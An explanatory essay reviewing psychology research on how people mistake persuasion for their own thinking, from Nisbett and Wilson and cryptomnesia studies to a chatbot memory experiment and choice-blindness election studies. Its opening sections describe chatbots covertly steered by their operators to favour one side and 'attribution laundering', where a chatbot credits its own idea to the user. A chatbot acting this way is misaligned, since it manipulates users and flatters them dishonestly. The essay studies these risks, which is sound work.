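# Detecting persuasion that users experience as their own discovery

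## How persuasion can be mistaken for one's own thinking

People sometimes change their minds under outside influence and later take the new belief, or the reasons for it, to be their own. Psychologists have studied parts of this since at least 1931, in experiments on problem solving, memory and choice. Chatbots have made it a practical concern because their conversations mix the user's ideas with the machine's, and the company that runs the chatbot can instruct it to favour one side. It is unsettled whether anyone, including the person, an experimenter or an outside auditor, can tell a steered belief from one the person reached unaided.

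Suppose a resident is undecided about a plan to close her town's main street to cars. She tells a chatbot that something about the plan bothers her, perhaps to do with the shops. The chatbot answers that she has identified the real difficulty, which is how the shops will get their deliveries. She had not thought of deliveries. Ten days later, she tells her neighbours at a public meeting that she has thought hard about the plan and concluded that deliveries make it unworkable.

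*Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) calls the chatbot's part in such an exchange "attribution laundering", meaning that the system does the thinking and then credits the user with it. Tuor blames training, because developers tune chatbots on human ratings of pairs of answers, and raters will tend to prefer an answer that finds a good idea in a muddled question to one that points out the muddle. The essay gives no data for this explanation, but the way it was written shows how hard it can be to tell whose ideas are whose. Tuor wrote it with the chatbot Claude and had the text coloured by origin (28% human and 72% AI, by character count). Claude's first colouring marked some human text as AI and some AI text as human, and even with the prompts to hand Tuor was unsure where to draw the line.

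### Four things a person may fail to notice

The resident may not know that her opinion changed, that the chatbot was pushing one side, that the point about deliveries came from the chatbot, or that this point persuaded her. She can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others, and checking each one requires different evidence.

People can fail to notice that their opinion has changed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of how well people report on their own mental processes, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing, the practice of transporting children to other schools to achieve racial integration. High-school students first gave their opinions on 30 social issues. One to two weeks later, they discussed busing in groups of three like-minded students plus a fourth, whom the researchers had given arguments for the opposite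 view. Most of the students who had supported busing opposed it after the discussion. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, reminding them that their recall would be checked. On average, the formerly pro-busing students remembered having opposed busing from the start, while a control group recalled its answers accurately. No student said that the discussion had changed their mind. This kind of error can be detected by comparing what people recall with a written record of their earlier answers.

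A person may know that her opinion changed without knowing that someone set up the system to change it. Covert persuasion is influence whose existence, purpose or source is not disclosed to the person. A single conversation seldom reveals it, because an honest adviser who thinks the evidence favors one side will also produce a one-sided conversation. The system's instructions and a large sample of its conversations with other users are better evidence.

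A user who takes a chatbot's idea for her own makes a source misattribution, an error in judging where a memory, idea or belief came from. If she presents the idea as hers in good faith, psychologists call this unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. A transcript would show who mentioned the idea first.

In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of how the placement of AI summaries affects their influence, participants' decisions often followed summaries they had marked as unhelpful. These participants did not think they trusted the AI much, so warning them to be sceptical would have added nothing new. They had not realised that the summary had already shaped their judgement.

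### Influence as a difference between two outcomes

To say that the chatbot influenced the resident is to make a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that people rate the street plan from 0 to 100. Write Yᵢ(s) for the rating that person i gives after talking to a chatbot that steers, and Yᵢ(e) for the rating that the same person would give after an even-handed exchange about the same plan. The influence on that person is then

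τᵢ = Yᵢ(s) − Yᵢ(e)

If the resident's answer is compared with the one she would have given without any conversation, everything she learned counts as influence, including facts that any fair adviser would have mentioned. Her own earlier answer is also a poor comparison, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time (regression to the mean). *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how dialogues with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, checked for this with a control group that also held a multi-turn conversation with an AI, but without the treatment. It also had some participants rate their belief before a prompt to elaborate on it, in case elaborating had distorted the first rating. People may disagree about what is "even-handed" where the evidence favours one side, so an auditor who uses this definition has to say in advance what the fair conversation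 would contain.

Under the definition, an influenced belief can be true and reasonable. In the main treatment of *Just the Facts*, the AI countered each participant's conspiracy belief with reasons and evidence, and a person who drops a conspiracy theory for good reasons is better informed, wherever the reasons came from. People also reach wrong conclusions on their own. But by mistaking the origin of her belief, the resident loses a reason to check it. If she thinks an argument about deliveries is her own, she cannot discount it as she would if she knew it came from the owner of the car park.

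Nobody can observe τᵢ. The resident had only one conversation, so the rating she would have given after the other is unknown. Holding the second conversation afterwards does not help, because she has already heard about deliveries. Experimenters instead assign people to the two chatbots at random. This makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their mean ratings estimates the mean of τᵢ. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) defines several average effects, including the effect of deploying one conversational system rather than another and the effect of experiencing one conversation rather than another. An experimenter can assign the system at random, but not the whole conversation, because the user writes part of it.

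A mean shift of 5 points doesn't show how individuals moved. Everyone could have moved by 5, a quarter of people could have moved by 20 while the rest didn't move, or half could have moved up by 20 and half down by 10.

Large effects allow some inference about individuals. Suppose 60% of people who talk to the steering chatbot later cite deliveries, compared with 2% of people who have the even-handed conversation. Then at least 58 of every 60 people who cite deliveries after the steering conversation would not have done so after the even-handed one, which is close to proof that the steering led the resident to cite them. If the figures were 12% and 10%, the same subtraction would guarantee this for only 2 of every 12 people, and there would be no way to tell which 2.

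### Correct reports and false alarms

Asking people whether a chatbot influenced them can show whether they detect influence, but only if uninfluenced people are asked too, because detection requires few false alarms as well as many correct reports. Suppose that 60% of influenced people say the chatbot influenced them, and 55% of uninfluenced people say the same. (Both figures are invented.) These answers hardly separate the two groups. Among 100 people of each kind, 115 say yes, and 60 of those (52%) are right. If influence is rarer, a yes is even less reliable. With 100 influenced people in a group of 1,000, 555 say yes, and about 11% of those are right.

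False alarms on this scale do occur. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, then asked whether the noise had affected their ratings of the film. The noise had no detectable effect, yet 55% of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

In another study by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. The pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when asked an open question about why they had given an answer, but when asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson then divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number influenced, which they calculated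 by subtracting the rate of intended answers without the cue from the rate with it. This "awareness ratio" ranged from 0 to 244% across eight target words. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the cue had probably influenced. Even a ratio of 100% would not prove that students had recognised the influence, because those who reported it might not be those who were influenced.

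### Judging where an idea came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people judge where a memory, idea or belief came from, a process called source monitoring. Its central claim is that people infer the source from what a memory contains, because memories carry no label that identifies it. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio (*Monitoring what is real*).

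Memories of things a person saw or heard tend to include more sensory detail and more about the time and place, while memories of things the person thought up tend to include more traces of the thinking, such as the effort of working out a step. These differences hold only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, as Johnson and Mitchell note in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*. People usually judge a memory's source quickly. When a mistake would be serious, they slow down and look for corroboration, and may then realise that the friend they clearly remember at a party was out of town that week.

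A chat offers few cues for remembering where an idea came from, because there is no face or voice to remember and all the ideas appear as text in the same window. Johnson and Mitchell list similarity between sources and divided attention among the conditions that raise the error rate. If the resident then spends ten minutes working out which shops need a van in the morning, she will remember putting a lot of real effort into an idea that wasn't originally hers.

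When a memory has too few distinctive features, people rely on how familiar the content feels or how easily they process it, which psychologists call fluency. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The AI Memory Gap* that chatbots may produce especially convincing illusions of authorship, because language models write very fluent text and people can mistake easy processing for a sign that they generated the material themselves.

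The laboratory evidence reviewed in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) is narrower than that. In one set of experiments, a researcher made words easier to process by flashing them just before the test. Participants then said more often that they had seen the words earlier, but not that they had heard them. Confusing seeing with hearing is quite different from confusing one's own ideas with a machine's. In their own experiments, Huang and Shanks found that people identified words faster when they went on to remember the source correctly, so fluency can accompany accurate memory too.

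### Explaining why one came to believe it

Even if the resident remembered perfectly who said what, she would still have to work out why the point won her over. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to such causes, and that when asked, they name one that seems plausible. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked.

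An older experiment they describe is closer to influence that people experience as their own discovery. In 1931, Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most could not find the hardest solution. After several minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. One explanation people gave was "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Even they may have been guessing, because Maier had also shown some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

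Confabulation is sincerely explaining one's choice or belief by something that is not its real cause. A shopper confabulates if she chooses one of four identical pairs of stockings and says she chose it for its texture. She knows which pair she picked but is wrong about why. In choice blindness, a person does not notice that someone has secretly changed their recorded choice or answer. A choice-blind shopper would accept a pair she had rejected and might explain what she liked about it.

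Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies could not show that people are never accurate. Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the thesis was unfalsifiable as stated and that several of the supporting studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalyzed one study and found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. They proposed that researchers ask under what conditions people have such access, which has proved the more useful question.

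The best modern evidence that people do have insight into their choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared these reports with the weights a statistical model estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants were drawing on something an outsider could not see. However, participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance,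 and no trait the researchers measured predicted it, including how insightful participants thought they were.

These results and the stockings study conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues put every attribute on the screen and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, whereas nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related philosophical point, that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper might know quite well how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position influenced the comparison. This may answer the sceptics, but the resident could still describe accurately how she weighed deliveries against cleaner air without knowing why she was considering deliveries at all.

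## Remembering a chatbot's ideas as one's own

The resident who opposes closing the main street may forget that the chatbot mentioned deliveries first, even though she read the word in a message she had not written. Psychologists have found since the 1980s that people lose track of who first mentioned an idea, especially after they have worked on it themselves. An experiment with a chatbot has now found large errors of the same sort.

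### Claiming another person's idea

Alan Brown, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, and his student Dana Murphy devised the standard procedure in 1989. People sit in groups of four and take turns naming examples of a category, such as sports or musical instruments, until each person has given four examples in every category. Each person then writes down only the examples he or she gave, followed by four new ones per category that nobody in the group has mentioned. The experimenter knows who said what and can therefore count every borrowed answer.

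In a *Wall Street Journal* article that SMU excerpted, Adam Grant reports that 75% of the participants claimed as their own at least one example that someone else in the group had given. When they tried to think of new examples, 71% repeated another member's, usually one from the person who had spoken just before them, while only 8% repeated one of their own. There were three times as many examples from other people as from the participant, which would explain part of the gap between those two figures but not most of it.

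The share of people who make such a mistake is much larger than the share of answers that are mistaken. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants took credit for other people's ideas in 3 to 9% of cases. The two sets of figures are compatible because someone who gives 16 answers, with a 9% chance of borrowing each one, has a 78% chance of borrowing at least once. Most participants therefore made the error, but typically only once or twice.

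Some of these errors may not have been sincere. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, note that Brown and Murphy made people write down as many examples as they had originally given, even if they couldn't remember that many. A participant who remembers only three of her four sports may fill the last line with one she knows was somebody else's. Many later experimenters let people leave blanks and told them not to guess, but people still claimed others' ideas.

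Hollins and colleagues also pointed out that experimenters had usually asked people to recall their own ideas but hardly ever their partner's, so they had little chance to see anyone credit a partner with an idea of their own. In one of their experiments, pairs of students took turns naming items in categories such as fruit, furniture and kitchen utensils, and later wrote what they could recall in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's. After a day, the students credited themselves with 9.4% of their partner's answers and credited their partner with 6.3% of their own. After a week, the figures were 22.1% and 17.2%. The difference between the two kinds of error was small enough to be chance. People seem to forget sources in both directions, so anyone who relies on users' memories to find out what a chatbot contributed should expect false alarms as well as missed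 cases.

People can also mistake a computer's ideas for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in puzzles and then tried to recall the words they had found themselves. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, but the task was also different, so the computer may not have been the reason.

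### Improving an idea makes people more likely to claim it

Brown and Murphy's participants heard an idea once and did nothing with it. People who argue over who had an idea have usually thought about it a lot, so Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect added a stage in which participants worked on the group's ideas before the memory test.

*When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005) describes experiments in which participants imagined and rated a quarter of the ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter, heard another quarter again, and did not revisit the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. Imagining and improving helped them equally to recall their own ideas correctly, but only improving made them claim more of other people's. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which participants had a financial incentive not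 to plagiarise.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, report from their earlier work that improving someone else's idea once can triple the rate at which people later claim it as their own, and that improving it twice can raise the rate as much as thirteenfold. They explain this in terms of source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from. Improving an idea leaves much the same traces of mental effort as coming up with it, so people can mistake one for the other. Picturing an idea leaves mainly visual traces, which are easier to distinguish from those of coming up with it.

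Stark and Perfect tested several other explanations. One possibility is that people claim improved ideas because they are more detailed. In *Elaboration inflation*, Stark and Perfect (2006) had some participants imagine ideas that another participant had already improved. These participants met the same detail without having to produce it, and they did not claim the ideas more often. Another possibility is that people prefer to claim good ideas. In another experiment, the researchers gave participants arbitrary ratings of the ideas, which they said came from a panel of judges, and asked for three improvements to some ideas, one to others and none to the rest. The more improvements participants made to an idea, the more often they claimed it as their own, regardless of its rating.

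A third possibility was personal relevance. A student who hears someone suggest using a brick as a doorstop, and has to improve on the idea, may picture the brick in her own hallway, painted to match the walls. A week later, she might remember picturing it there and think the idea was hers. To test this, Perfect and Stark had students improve some ideas so that they themselves would be more likely to use them, and improve others for someone aged 65 or over. In the first experiment, 27 students thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. In the second, 29 students suggested ways to improve their course, their university's facilities, the city centre and student life. The table shows what share of the ideas students listed as their own had come from someone else.

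| What students did with the ideas | Uses for objects | University and city |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved them for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved them for an older person | 36.2% | 41.1% |

The last two rows are almost identical, so personal relevance does not explain the effect. The student would have been about as likely to claim the doorstop as her own idea if she had redesigned it for a pensioner.

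These percentages describe what students wrote down, not the chance that they would claim any particular idea. In the first experiment, the average student claimed 0.26 ideas that came from other people and that she had done nothing with, and 1.37 that she had improved for her own use. In a full group of four, each student had 12 ideas from other people in each condition, so the chance of claiming any one of them rose about fivefold, from about 2% to about 11%. Students still left roughly nine out of ten improved ideas unclaimed. They had probably forgotten many of these, since they also failed to recall a good part of their own.

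When students had to produce new ideas, improving an old one did not make them more likely to offer it as new. They seem to have remembered the idea and forgotten only whose it was. If the resident's memory works the same way, she would remember that deliveries came up in the chat and mistakenly remember raising the subject herself, rather than think it had first occurred to her at the public meeting.

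Improving ideas also appears to bias memory errors towards claiming other people's ideas. Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, paired each participant with an actor who claimed to be an expert on one of two topics. As Hollins and colleagues summarise the results, when ideas had not been improved, participants credited their own to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's, but the pattern reversed for improved ideas. A general blurring of memory would not produce that reversal. The partner's supposed expertise made no difference to how often participants claimed the partner's ideas when recalling their own, which suggests that respect for a knowledgeable source offers little protection against this error.

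One reasonable objection is that someone who has improved an idea three times has contributed to it, and might call it hers because she thinks she has earned it. Participants also made the error when the researchers asked them directly about the source of each idea, which makes a loose reading of the instructions less likely. But money probably would not change the answer of someone who sincerely regards the improved version as her own, so the experiments cannot fully separate a mistaken memory from a generous view of authorship.

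### Ideas and sentences from a chatbot, a week later

Zindulka and colleagues extended this research to chatbots in *The AI Memory Gap*. Their 184 participants, from the United States and Britain, each entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each of eight practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans or helping older patients remember their medicine. They worked alone on half the problems and with a chatbot, GPT-4.1-mini, on the other half. After entering all 40 ideas, they wrote a sentence explaining each, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. Every participant therefore produced all four combinations: own idea and own sentence, chatbot idea and own sentence, own idea and chatbot sentence, and both from the chatbot.

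One participant, for example, took "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot as an answer to extreme weather, then wrote their own sentence about buildings, roads and utilities that can withstand storms.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the keywords, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it and, if so, whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support". They then answered the same question about the wording. Almost no one expected the test. At the start of the second session, participants guessed what it would be about, and only 18 mentioned remembering their earlier work.

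The table gives the estimated accuracy for sentences that participants remembered working on.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants had only two possible answers, so every wrong answer about a chatbot's idea was a claim to have had it alone. When they had written the sentence themselves, they claimed 62.3% of the chatbot's ideas that they remembered working on, more than the 50% expected from guessing. When the chatbot had also written the sentence, they claimed only 20.7% of its ideas. Participants also credited the chatbot with 36.0% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence, but with only 7.6% when they had written it.

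Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer fell by as much as 95%. This is easy to misread as the drop in accuracy, which was 55 percentage points. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and they fell from about 12 to 1 when participants had done everything themselves to about 0.6 to 1 when they had explained a chatbot's idea in their own words.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how reliably people's answers reveal where an idea came from. Suppose that half the ideas in the sentences participants wrote themselves came from the chatbot. Participants would answer "with AI support" for 37.7% of the chatbot's ideas and 7.6% of their own, so that answer would be right about 83% of the time. They would answer "on my own" for 62.3% of the chatbot's ideas and 92.4% of their own, so that answer would be right only about 60% of the time. The resident's neighbours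 could therefore be fairly sure she was right if she said the chatbot had given her the point about deliveries, but they would learn little if she said she had thought of it herself.

The pattern looks like the idea-improvement effect, because writing a sentence about an idea requires some of the same work as improving it. But there is a simpler explanation for part of it. Participants were looking at a sentence when they judged where an idea came from, and they may have credited themselves with ideas written in their own style and the chatbot with ideas written in polished sentences. That would account for both large errors, including the 36.0% of their own ideas that participants attributed to the chatbot, which Stark and Perfect's explanation does not obviously predict. When asked, 58.2% of participants said that features such as tone, grammar, length or British spelling could help them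 decide.

This explanation can't account for Stark and Perfect's results, since their students saw only a prompt such as "brick" and had to recall the ideas from memory. A chatbot experiment that showed people the original keywords and hid the sentence would help show how much each cause contributes. The resident's situation is somewhere in between, because she has no sentence in front of her at the public meeting but has already put the point in her own words several times.

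Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants relied mostly on memory and not just on the style of the text. They note that people are right only 50 to 55% of the time in studies that ask them to pick out AI-generated text, while their own participants were right about the wording at least 79% of the time. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people in those studies usually judge text by strangers and can probably recognise their own writing much more easily.

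### Separating memory from guessing

A person who has forgotten where an idea came from still has to choose one of the two answers, and will often be right by luck. Zindulka and colleagues estimated how often this happened with a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that treats each answer as the end of a branching series of mental steps. A person recognises the item with probability d and, having recognised it, remembers its source with probability s. Someone who does not remember the source guesses "with AI support" with probability β and "on my own" with probability 1 − β. The model also includes f, the probability of claiming to recognise a sentence the person never saw.

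For a recognised idea that came from the chatbot, the probability of a correct answer is then

s + (1 − s)β

and for a recognised idea that was the participant's own it is

s + (1 − s)(1 − β)

For ideas, the researchers estimated d at 0.86, s at 0.39 and β at 0.43. Of 100 chatbot ideas that participants recognised, they would remember the source of 39 and guess at the other 61. They would guess about 26 correctly and claim the other 35 as their own. A simple count would therefore show 65 correct answers, although participants remembered only 39 of the sources. Participants remembered the source of wording better, with s at 0.62.

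When people had forgotten the source, they tended to guess that ideas were their own and that wording came from the chatbot (β = 0.60 for wording). Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a bare idea resembles a person's own thought, particularly after they have developed it, while a fluent sentence looks like something a chatbot would write. The tendency to claim ideas matters more for covert persuasion, because a user can easily forget a chatbot's phrasing and keep its argument.

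The model cannot explain the 37.7%, though, because the researchers fitted a single value of s for all ideas, whoever had written the sentence. With s at 0.39, accuracy could never fall below 39%, even if everyone who had forgotten the source guessed "on my own". Memory, guessing or both must therefore have differed for chatbot ideas that participants explained themselves. Zindulka and colleagues also tried to model answers about ideas and wording together, but that version failed to reproduce how closely the two kinds of answer were related. They advise treating the estimates as averages over all the items.

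The model makes two other assumptions that affect how to interpret the numbers. First, it counts every "yes" to a sentence from the first session as genuine recognition. Participants also said yes to about 27% of the sentences they had never seen, so some of those guessing at a source had probably not remembered the item. Second, the model assumes that participants either remember the source correctly or forget it and guess. This leaves out false memories, in which a participant vividly remembers having had an idea that the chatbot supplied. It matters whether the 62.3% were mostly guesses or mostly false memories, because a person who knows she is guessing might agree to check the chat log.

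### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants seemed unaware that they were guessing. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and their average rating for an idea's source was 80.0 when they had written a sentence about a chatbot's idea, compared with 85.2 when they had done everything themselves. They were slightly less confident when the chatbot was involved, but still far too confident.

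The researchers also compared confidence in right and wrong answers, which is more useful for detection. For ideas that participants had both thought of and explained, they were 10.6 points more confident when they were right. For chatbot ideas that they had explained themselves, the gap was 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was slightly negative. An auditor who kept only the confident answers would discard a lot of data and still have about the same proportion of errors.

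Participants' confidence matched their accuracy better for wording than for ideas. When judging who wrote the wording, they were between 5.5 and 11 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones in all four combinations. A user may therefore have a fairly good sense of which sentences in a text she wrote, but no sense of whether the idea behind the text was hers.

At the end, participants estimated what percentage of their answers had been correct. On average, their estimates were 1.12 times their actual scores for ideas and 1.06 times for wording, so someone who scored 60% on ideas would typically have guessed about 67%. That is modest overconfidence for such a poor memory, but the comparison is rough. The researchers' score counted correctly rejecting an unseen sentence as a success and failing to recognise one's own sentence as a failure, while participants were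 estimating only how many ideas they had "assigned correctly".

Participants who believed they had remembered the sources of ideas well had done barely better than those who believed they had done badly (a correlation of 0.13, which could be chance). For wording, the correlation was 0.25. An employer or a teacher who asked people how reliable their memory of AI help was would therefore learn almost nothing about who could correctly recall which ideas were their own. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that rules requiring people to declare their use of AI cannot rely on memory, and they recommend that software keep a log.

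### Neutral problems and pasted text

The interface made the chatbot's contributions unusually distinct. In the AI conditions, participants could paste text from the chatbot and delete parts of it, but they could not type. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. In ordinary use, people retype a suggestion, merge it with their own ideas and ask for another version. If that reworking has the effect Stark and Perfect found, ordinary users may claim even more of a chatbot's ideas as their own.

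The restriction could also have made memory worse, because pasting takes little thought. Participants recognised 97.6% of the items they had produced entirely alone but 87.9% of those they had pasted at both stages (estimated in the same way as the figures in the table). People who had argued with the chatbot or rejected its first suggestion might have remembered its contribution better. The experiment also had no human partner, so it provides no evidence that people confuse a chatbot's ideas with their own more often than they confuse a colleague's. Perfect and Stark's rates can't be used for this comparison, because they give the share of claimed ideas that came from someone else, whereas the 62.3% is the share of the chatbot's remembered ideas that people claimed.

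Zindulka and colleagues chose problems that would not provoke strong feelings or seem opinionated. Hardly anyone has a stake in whether the idea of training staff to spot scam emails was theirs. On a question like the street plan, people might pay more attention to who is speaking, particularly if they suspect an interest behind it. They might also already know more about the topic. Six participants said that sources were easier to remember for topics they knew well, and one of them mentioned knowing a lot about ocean plastic. But people with strong views have probably rehearsed their arguments many times, and each rehearsal could work like another round of improvement. Nobody has run the experiment on contested beliefs, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

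The main difference between this experiment and the resident's case is that the chatbot was told only to be a helpful assistant, not to persuade anyone. The experiment also did not measure what participants believed before or after using it. Mistaking a chatbot's idea for one's own and being convinced by it can each happen without the other. To learn whether the mistake makes persuasion stronger or longer lasting, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that steers them toward a view or to an even-handed one, measure their opinions, and ask a week later what they now think and who first raised each argument.

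## Defending survey answers one never gave

A week gives people time to forget who suggested an idea, but they can lose track of their own answers within minutes. A group at Lund University in Sweden described this effect in 2005 and named it choice blindness. The experimenters secretly alter a person's answer, present it as her own and ask her to explain it. Because they know her original answer, they can be sure that her explanation is not the reason she gave it. Nisbett and Wilson could show only that many shoppers in a group were wrong about their reasons, not which ones.

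In the first experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of these switches at once, and no more than 26% including those they reported in an interview afterwards. Some of them praised features that only the rejected face had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as certain, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

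The amount of awareness the researchers found depended on how specific their questions were. The interview began with general questions and ended with a full description of the trick. If it had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, it would have added only one detection to those made during the task. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice such a switch. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would spot the switches if told to look for them, so participants probably missed them because they saw no need to check.

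### Moral opinions on a trick clipboard

People may not care much which of two strangers they called attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the same thing with moral opinions (*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated abstract principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

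The statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page of a questionnaire on a clipboard, covering the same list with some of the statements reversed. After rating the statements, the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second page, and stronger glue on the back pulled off the slip. When she returned to the first page, her ratings stood next to the reversed statements. If she had given a 9 to the claim that large-scale surveillance should be forbidden, she now appeared to have given a 9 to the claim that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked her to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, then summed up her apparent view and asked her to explain it.

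Participants immediately noticed 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues. Counting the reversals they mentioned only in the interview raises these figures to 44.4% and 50.0%. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers.

Many participants also argued for the altered answers. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own earlier view at least once. The raters' guesses about how strongly each person agreed with a statement correlated at least as well with the altered answers (0.71) as with the unaltered ones (0.59). An auditor with only the transcripts would therefore have had little chance of picking out the altered answers.

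### A false political profile before an election

In the final weeks of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, the researchers went further and altered enough answers to put people in the opposite political camp. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) recruited 162 people in Malmö and Lund who intended to vote but had not yet done so. They excluded two because the glued paper fell off, which left 113 people with altered answers and 47 controls.

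Each participant first marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line that ran from certain support for the Social Democrats and Greens to certain support for the conservative coalition, with undecided in the middle. They then rated 12 policies that divided the two coalitions, such as raising the petrol tax and bringing back the wealth tax. Meanwhile, the experimenter watched and filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other side, then hid it under a notebook with glue on its back. When the participant handed over the questionnaire, the experimenter put the notebook on top, which stuck the false answers over the real ones.

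The experimenters altered an average of 6.8 answers per person, moving each about 36 mm. Participants explained about four of their altered answers and corrected 22% of those they explained. 47% of participants corrected nothing. Those who made corrections said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the researchers.

The experimenter then laid a transparent red and blue sheet over the answers and counted with the participant how many favoured each coalition. Enough corrections would have reversed the manipulation, but 92% of participants still ended up with a score that contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. Hall and colleagues point out that once people have accepted the separate answers, they accept the total almost automatically, because they can see that the sum is right.

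Finally, participants marked their voting intention again. Those with altered answers moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false score. The control group, who had added up their real answers, moved 1.7 mm towards their true score, so people were not just drifting to the middle of the line. The difference is about 14 points on a 100-point scale, which is large given that nobody argued for a position during the conversation.

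The size of the shift varied widely among participants. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other, moving 71 mm on average, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, moving 27 mm. These two groups would account for about three-quarters of the average shift. Overall, the trick changed the category of little more than a third of participants. The study's best-known figure, that 48% were open to changing sides compared with about 10% undecided in the polls, is higher because it includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. It is also unknown whether anyone's vote would have changed, because the researchers revealed the trick immediately afterwards.

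### A week later

To find out whether such changes last, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling participants the truth. They ran the experiment twice, with 140 and 232 people. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the other half also explained why they held that view. Everyone rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

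Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives the average movement towards the false answer on a 100-mm scale, calculated from the researchers' model of both experiments combined.

| Altered answers that participants | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and explained | 30.3 mm | 20.2 mm |
| Accepted without explaining | 19.6 mm | 10.5 mm |
| Corrected after being asked to explain | 3.9 mm | 1.7 mm |
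| Corrected without being asked to explain | 3.0 mm | 1.5 mm |

In the second experiment, 47% of the accepted answers were still on the wrong side of the midpoint after a week. Among the unaltered answers, 17% were also on the wrong side, because people sometimes change their answers anyway.

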